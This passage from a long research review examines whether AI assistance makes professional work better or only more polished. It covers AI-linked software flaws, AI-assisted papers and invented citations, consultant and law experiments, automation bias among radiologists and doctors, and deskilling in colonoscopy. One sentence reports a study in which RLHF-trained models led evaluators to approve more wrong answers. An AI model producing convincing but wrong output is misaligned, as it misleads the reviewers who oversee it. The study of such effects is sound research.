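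Starlog describes how the system traces a vulnerability back from its fix. Suppose developers add a missing path check to an archive importer. The system searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the unsafe code. It then looks in that commit's records for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, and uses a language model to confirm that the commit caused the vulnerability.

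This can miss a lot. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the project scanned had a repair to trace. Code pasted from a chatbot or written with ordinary autocomplete usually carries no sign of AI use. Tools that leave a signature will therefore appear more often in the results than tools that don't, even if their code is equally safe.

The system can also wrongly attribute a flaw to AI. A signature on a commit shows that a tool was involved, but a human may have written the faulty line or told the tool to write it that way. If an agent only moves an old vulnerable function to another file, its commit may look like the origin of the flaw. Georgia Tech uses the language model to check for such cases but warns that the results may still contain errors.

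The number of vulnerabilities found in AI-written code also rises when agents write more code, so even a perfect count wouldn't show whether AI makes software less secure. METR estimated that Claude Code alone accounted for roughly 4% of all commits on GitHub in early 2026. To turn the monthly counts into a rate, researchers would need to know how much AI-written code was in use and how long it had been exposed to attackers. For comparison, they would need the same figures for human-written code of the same age and kind.

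## Do papers, consulting reports and legal work get better or only read better?

Researchers can test a program by attacking it, but they have no such test for a paper on labour markets or a memo to a client. They rely on indirect measures of quality, such as whether a journal publishes the paper, what score a reviewer gives it, or whether the works it cites exist. Each measure captures only part of substantive quality, and reviewers may give higher scores for polish.

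### Complex prose used to go with better papers

Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. The papers date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

To find AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. If a later abstract matched the model's word pattern closely enough, they counted it as AI-assisted and its authors as AI adopters from then on.

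Authors who adopted AI posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar authors who hadn't. These figures exclude core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. The gains were largest for people who probably found writing in English hardest. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

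The estimates may be too high. Someone who posts ten papers gives the detector ten chances to flag one, and an adoption date can only fall in a month when the author posted something. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption date may depend on how productive an author already was.

They then tested whether complex writing still indicates a good paper. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of a standard readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

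reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Long sentences and words lower reading ease and so raise complexity. The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for each preprint's quality.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found this reversal in all three archives, and it remained after they adjusted for field and month. They also found it when they measured word length alone, or the use of promotional language.

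An unpublished preprint hasn't necessarily been rejected, though. A paper posted in May 2024 had about a month to get through peer review, and some authors never submit to a journal. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that releases reviews even for rejected papers. They replaced publication with the scores from about 28,000 reviews, so that every paper had a rating from people who had read it, and found the same reversal.

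### Did AI make those papers worse?

The reversal shows that polished prose is no longer a reliable sign of a good paper. But Kusumegi and colleagues couldn't compare any paper with the version its authors would have written without AI, so they can't show that AI made a given paper worse.

At ICLR, the AI-assisted papers with the most complex prose got lower scores, so the results don't show that complex prose fooled the reviewers. Some reviewers may have recognised the style and marked it down, in which case the scores would understate these papers' quality.

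Authors with weaker papers may also rely more on AI. Suppose AI improves only the prose, and authors with weak results let it rewrite everything while those with strong results ask it to fix a few sentences. The weaker papers would then have the most complex prose, and the reversal would appear even though AI had not changed any findings.

This is a real possibility because the complexity score partly reflects how much the AI edited. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and other models polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. The models used longer words but shorter sentences. The readability formula is much more sensitive to word length than to sentence length. If the average sentence shrinks from 25 words to 23 while the average word grows from 1.9 syllables to 2.0, the reading ease falls from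 about 21 to 14, so the text counts as more complex.

The detector also misses many careful users. It examines only abstracts, and Kusumegi and colleagues say it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. An expert who drafts with AI and then rewrites every paragraph probably counts as an unaided author in this study. People who kept the model's wording therefore make up too large a share of the AI-assisted group.

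Comparing researchers with themselves avoids part of the selection problem. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained the grant proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that two large American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated AI use from the abstracts in much the same way, then compared each investigator's proposals to see whether those involving more AI did better or worse.

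At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. At NSF, there was no significant difference. If AI generally damaged proposals in ways that expert reviewers could see, proposals that used more AI should have been less likely to be funded.

Reviewers may have funded the NIH proposals because they read better. NIH grants with high AI use produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but Qian and colleagues found no significant increase in highly cited ones. Proposals with more AI involvement were also more similar to work that the same agency had recently funded. Having a model rewrite old abstracts hardly changed this similarity, so the difference probably lies in the ideas as well as the wording. These findings are correlations, and researchers might use AI more for routine projects than for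 ambitious ones.

All of this evidence concerns early tools. The preprint data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and AI research agents were available. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have larger effects, which could strengthen or reverse the patterns they found.

### More papers for the same moderators

Even if the average paper is as good as before, someone has to sort through more of them. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit.

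Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each author submit no more than two new papers a month and have no more than three active submissions at a time. arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but volunteer moderators check that they meet basic scholarly standards. The moderators used to restrict people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris says that with AI, nobody is sure what number is plausible, and that the cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv works out new rules and improves its tools.

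arXiv's complaints are about substance as well as volume. Gault (2026) quotes its description of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies that authors have sliced into several articles, and a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

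The cap followed several other restrictions. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October. The cap may have stopped the most prolific submitters, since few people write more than two papers a month. But much of the growth probably comes from many authors who each write a little more, and a limit on individuals doesn't prevent that.

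Submission counts don't show how many of the extra papers are bad. The moderators see the worst submissions, so their impressions don't measure the error rate either.

### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are firmer evidence. Language models sometimes generate citations to nonexistent papers, with plausible titles, authors and journals. Checking whether a paper exists takes little expertise, and a careful author working without AI would almost never cite one that doesn't.

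*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each cited title in two large databases, then looked for the unmatched ones in Google Scholar. Some real works never turn up in such searches because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers estimated the share of invented references from how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT. If 1% of references had failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.39% failed now, they would estimate that 0.39% were invented.

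By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Fields and papers with more signs of AI writing had more invented references.

The unmatched references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half of the references couldn't be matched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 points. Most of the affected papers therefore look normal, which is consistent with authors accepting some of a model's suggested references without opening them.

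The strictest large count of fabricated references in published papers comes from an audit by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet. The audit covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the automated checker's flags were correct.

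Both audits found that the problem is growing fast, but their estimates of its size differ. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in one paper in 458, or 0.22%, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The Lancet audit counted only references individually identified as fabricated, so it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues counted everything above the old failure rate, which could include some real works not yet in the databases. The true figure for biomedicine may well lie between the two estimates.

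Smaller audits of peer-reviewed conferences have similar results. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They found invented references in nearly 300 papers, half of them from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 invented references, in 14 papers, and called them "relatively rare in absolute terms". But the number of invented references at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

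Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. They also estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had fewer invented references and the least influential tenth had more, but there was no clear trend in between.

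An invented reference shows that nobody opened that source, though the paper's results may still be right. AI has clearly made this kind of error more common, since the comparison is with the same archives before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real papers for claims they don't make is a worse and more common problem. Catching those errors requires reading the cited paper, and no automatic method does this reliably yet.

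Established experts produced relatively few of the invented references. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors whose papers were similar but contained none. By 2025, they had largely caught up in output. AI may therefore be lowering the average quality of the literature by letting less experienced or less careful people publish more, even if it doesn't harm any expert's work.

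There is also some evidence that AI helps researchers find sources. In the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers who adopted AI cited 11.9% more books than before, as well as newer and slightly less famous work. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references leaned towards already prominent authors. Both findings could be true if most adopters use AI to search more widely while careless ones paste in whatever names it produces.

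### Consultants who wrote better and were wrong more often

Experiments, unlike archives, can show what the same people would have produced without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. All of them worked on tasks within their own field. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with GPT-4, with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts, or without AI.

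About half of the consultants developed ideas for new products through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews and write a persuasive recommendation. Senior people at the firm designed the problem to be realistic, and the researchers selected it because the model could not do it well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
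| **Product tasks** | | | |
| Quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Average time | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| **Business problem** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Rated coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the product tasks, AI improved speed and quality. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average by 17%.

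On the business problem, 16% of answers were wrong without AI, compared with about 35% across the two groups that used it, but the AI groups' answers were rated more coherent. The ratings average right and wrong answers together, so they don't show how coherent the wrong ones were. Still, a client judging the reports by coherence would, on average, have preferred those from the groups that were wrong more often. This is the clearest experimental case of work that looks better but is worse among the studies of professionals covered so far.

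The researchers picked a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, so its bad advice isn't surprising. But most of the consultants who used it could presumably have found the right answer on their own, as 84% of their colleagues did. The prompt guide didn't help them notice that the advice was bad. Consultants who received the guide did even worse than those who used GPT-4 without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

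The experiment doesn't measure how often real consulting work contains such problems. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model may well solve this one. But a better model moves the boundary of what AI can do without making it easier to see. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this boundary "jagged" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it.

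The consultants with AI also finished the business problem sooner, perhaps because they checked less or just because they spent less time typing. The experiment timed only the task as a whole, so either explanation is possible.

### Law students with tools that look things up

A later experiment in law found that AI improved the work overall. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 upper-level law students six legal tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students worked with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that bases its answers on real legal sources it retrieves.

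Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work, whereas earlier research with GPT-4 had mainly found that it made legal work faster. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

Students who used o1-preview produced deeper legal analysis, but their work also contained some hallucinations (invented cases or facts). Students who used Vincent AI had roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. AI could therefore improve students' work without adding invented material, at least when the tool could look up its sources.

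A grader's overall score can hide this difference. A memo with a deeper argument and one invented case might well earn a higher mark than a shallow memo with none, but a lawyer who files the first memo could face court sanctions. The participants were students, and experienced lawyers might gain less from the tools, as the stronger consultants did. They might also be better at spotting a case that doesn't exist.

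### When do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The consultants did better with AI on one kind of task and worse on another, and research as a whole is similarly mixed. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

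The losses came from decision tasks, such as choosing between diagnoses or judging whether a review is fake. Results were significantly better for tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image, and these showed a small gain on average. But only about one in ten results came from a creative task, and the gain could be due to chance. The same researchers' larger 2026 analysis, which covered only generative AI, found a similar overall shortfall.

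Most professional work mixes the two types. A consultant decides which option is right and then writes the case for it, and a scientist interprets the data before writing the paper. The business problem shows how AI can improve the writing while making the decision worse. A single quality score for the whole report would combine the two effects.

The meta-analysis also found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The business problem is an exception, because GPT-4 made the consultants worse even though they were good at the problem and it wasn't. In many of the older experiments, the AI gave only a label or a probability, which a confident expert can easily overrule. GPT-4 could write a full recommendation with reasons, which may be harder to reject.

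"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores, while a consultant has to choose before starting work. The best strategy in the 2023 experiment would have been to use GPT-4 for the product tasks and ignore it for the business problem, but nobody told the consultants which tasks it would help with.

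## Do experts check less when AI does the drafting?

The consultants who used GPT-4 on the business problem may have checked less, but the experiment couldn't show whether they did. Most checking happens in someone's head, so researchers usually measure deference instead, by planting an error in the AI's advice and counting how often people accept it. Experts often accept the error, even when they would probably have been right on their own. There is much less evidence that they also check less carefully, and most of it comes from doctors judging cases rather than people reviewing drafts.

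### Watching a machine that usually works

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which often means watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. They also stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked well for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

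Operators also need something to check the computer against. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge calls checking such a computer "an impossible task".

Someone reviewing an AI-written report has some advantages over someone watching a steady dial, since they can reread a page and a report is more interesting. But they still face both difficulties if the assistant is usually right and knows more about the subject than they do.

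*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Most research found that computerised advice improved clinicians' performance overall. But when the advice was wrong, it raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so a clinician who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with bad advice. Workload, time pressure and task complexity all influenced automation bias.

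Reviews differ on whether training helps. Goddard and colleagues list it among the factors that can reduce automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that training and instructions can't prevent this bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Both could be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

The bias can harm patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

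### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
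|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they didn't test anyone without AI. Part of each gap may therefore come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

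*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, with a real AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

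The study was a small pilot, and the readings with AI always came second. The researchers also filled the test set with AI mistakes, including 14 of the 40 cancers that the AI had missed. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many cancers readers miss in ordinary screening, where the mix of cases is very different.

The eye-tracking data are some of the only direct evidence on checking. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Looking less isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent less time on the unsuspicious parts of the breast and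 detected cancer more accurately.

When the AI wrongly marked something on a healthy mammogram, however, Taib's readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases, up from 21% without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think readers may dismiss false alarms and that vendors should therefore prioritize reducing missed cancers.

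A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also tested false alarms. Its nine readers saw scans on which the AI had marked nonexistent bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as normal without AI and only 23.3% with it. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

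These studies are small, but they suggest that experience protects people better against false alarms than against omissions. A false alarm points an expert to a particular spot, and skill helps them see that nothing is wrong there. To catch an omission, they have to search everywhere, as they would without the AI's help. The missing path check in the archive importer is also an omission, because no line of the code looks wrong and the reviewer has to think of the missing one.

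### Doctors who get wrong advice from a language model

A language model can also give reasons for its diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the doctors, but for the other 22 the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

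The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so if the whole difference came from the cases with flawed advice, scores on those were about 28 points lower. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

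The course didn't make the doctors immune to wrong AI advice, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a half-wrong assistant is worse than none. A larger simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a no-AI baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

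### Does polish itself lower scrutiny?

People might defer to an AI because it is usually right, because they are busy, or because its answer looks finished. Only the last reason involves polish, and its effect is the hardest to isolate.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides suggestive evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026, using another Claude model to classify what users did. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artefact, meaning an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave more instructions and questioned the result less:

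| What the user did | Difference when Claude made an artefact, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Refined the work over several rounds | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

The drop in questioning is odd, because users who refined their work were generally 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. More refining should have come with more questioning.

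Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished when it looks finished, but gives two other explanations. Artefacts may involve tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout. Users may also check the artefacts outside the conversation, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. This is a serious possibility, since running a program is the natural way to check it. The data don't show which users were experts or which artefacts contained mistakes.

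Surveys can cover checking that happens outside the chat, but people may not remember it accurately. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The researchers didn't measure how much the workers actually checked. Self-reports like these are weak evidence in either direction, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed with AI.

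In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept confident answers. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Their first experiment gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

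People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it 79.8% of the time. Many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better than the 79.8% figure does. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers.

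People sometimes check more carefully when they have a reason to. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, as PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports. Professionals have reputations to protect, so they may check more than people solving puzzles in a laboratory, but they seldom get such immediate feedback.

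The participants weren't experts. The chatbot also presented every wrong answer confidently, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence mattered. Wharton Executive Education (2026) offers a plausible reason why it would matter. Human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to think for themselves, but a fluent answer with no visible doubt doesn't.

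Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern when they varied how AI output was presented. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, they asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

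| Format of GPT-4's advice | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

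Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when these came with detailed reasoning as when they came alone, which suggests that a fuller answer doesn't lower scrutiny by itself. The ranked list of possible diagnoses misled them much more, perhaps because doctors normally work through such a list themselves and it looked like a careful colleague's work.

The formats are hard to compare because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats. On the cases where it was equally right or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, so some of the 12-point gain may come from better advice rather than better checking. Still, the results count against a simple rule that experts check more polished or more detailed output less. Detail can also help an expert find an error by giving them more to check.

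Polish can cause harm even if people check just as much. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, though they spent no less time on them, so timing reviewers would not reveal the problem.

### When it makes sense to trust the AI

An expert who accepts an AI's wrong answer hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. Suppose an expert working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an assistant gets 95 right. Suppose also that the expert is just as accurate on the five cases the assistant gets wrong as on the others:

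| What the expert does | Right in the 95 cases where the AI is right | Right in the 5 cases where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, or overrules the AI at every disagreement | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Accepts every answer | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Overrules the AI only when it is wrong | 95 | 4 | 99 |

Accepting every answer cuts the errors from 20 to 5. This is a sensible policy if the expert can't tell which answers are wrong, although it means getting four cases wrong that they would have got right alone. An experiment that tested only the five cases the AI gets wrong would find that it had lowered the expert's accuracy from 80% to zero. Studies with planted errors measure this kind of harm by showing how people respond to wrong advice. Whether using the AI makes them worse overall also depends on how often its advice is wrong in real work.

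The harm each error does matters too. If all errors are equally harmful, accepting everything is better than working alone, because it leaves five errors instead of 20. But if the AI's errors are on average more than four times as harmful as the expert's, accepting everything does more damage. This could happen if the expert's mistakes are mostly minor slips that somebody soon corrects, while the AI's are subtle and end up in a finished product.

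As the assistant improves, checking also becomes less rewarding. If each check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, an expert reviewing a 95% accurate assistant finds one error about every 3.3 hours. With a 99.5% accurate assistant, the expert finds one about every 33 hours. Many people would stop checking long before that, often for good reasons, and the remaining errors would then go uncaught. The operators Bainbridge described had the same trouble with systems that rarely failed.

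Computer advice has both improved and worsened doctors' decisions. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, asked 26 general practitioners to write prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, then showed them a computer's advice and let them change their answers. The advice was right 70% of the time and raised the doctors' accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases (about 68) and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2% (about 27).

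The doctors would have done even better, at 70%, by accepting all of the advice. So they trusted the computer too much in some cases and too little in others. In Shaw and Nave's study, people using a chatbot that was right half the time accepted many of its wrong answers, but on average they still solved slightly more of the puzzles than people working alone, about 51% compared with 46%.

### Experts also reject good advice

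Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial with 50 doctors, some of whom could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors with it showed no statistically significant improvement over those without. Some may have seen the right diagnosis and kept their own, and others may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. The doctors with GPT-4 took about as long per case as those without it (a median of 519 seconds, compared with 565), so the trial provides no clear evidence that they rushed. A later trial, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a modest improvement with GPT-4.

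Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

Doctors may also be more cautious with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual clinics, where the notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those written without it. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying its text, but not that they checked its assessments, since doctors who ignored the chatbot would have written the same notes.

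Experts can be averse to algorithms in general and still defer to them in particular cases. In Goddard's experiment, how often doctors changed their prescriptions depended on their confidence in their own decision, their trust in that particular system and the difficulty of the case. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that people defer more when an AI's answer is harder to verify. An expert may therefore overrule an assistant on familiar questions, even though it is often right about them, and accept its answers to hard questions, where nobody else is likely to catch a mistake.

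## Do experts lose skill when they rely on AI?

An expert who accepts an AI's wrong answer may still be able to find the right one alone. The best-known evidence that relying on AI can erode that ability comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced a tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done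 without it in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

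Without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in about 6 fewer patients out of every 100 than they had before, a 21% drop from the original rate. The plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 fewer patients per 100, or roughly 6% to 37% of the original rate.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

Neither figure shows how many adenomas the endoscopists missed, because nobody knows how many patients had one. Suppose 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods. The endoscopists would then have found one in 71% of those patients before the tool arrived and only 56% afterwards, a serious decline. But if only 31.5% of the later patients had an adenoma, the endoscopists could have found one in 71% of those patients, just as before, and still had a detection rate of 22.4%.

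The patients changed when Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the extra ones probably replaced screening appointments. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the study's count did, which makes workload easier to dismiss as an explanation than the change in patients.

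The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the estimated effect. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Shorter inspections could explain the whole fall in the detection rate, but as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

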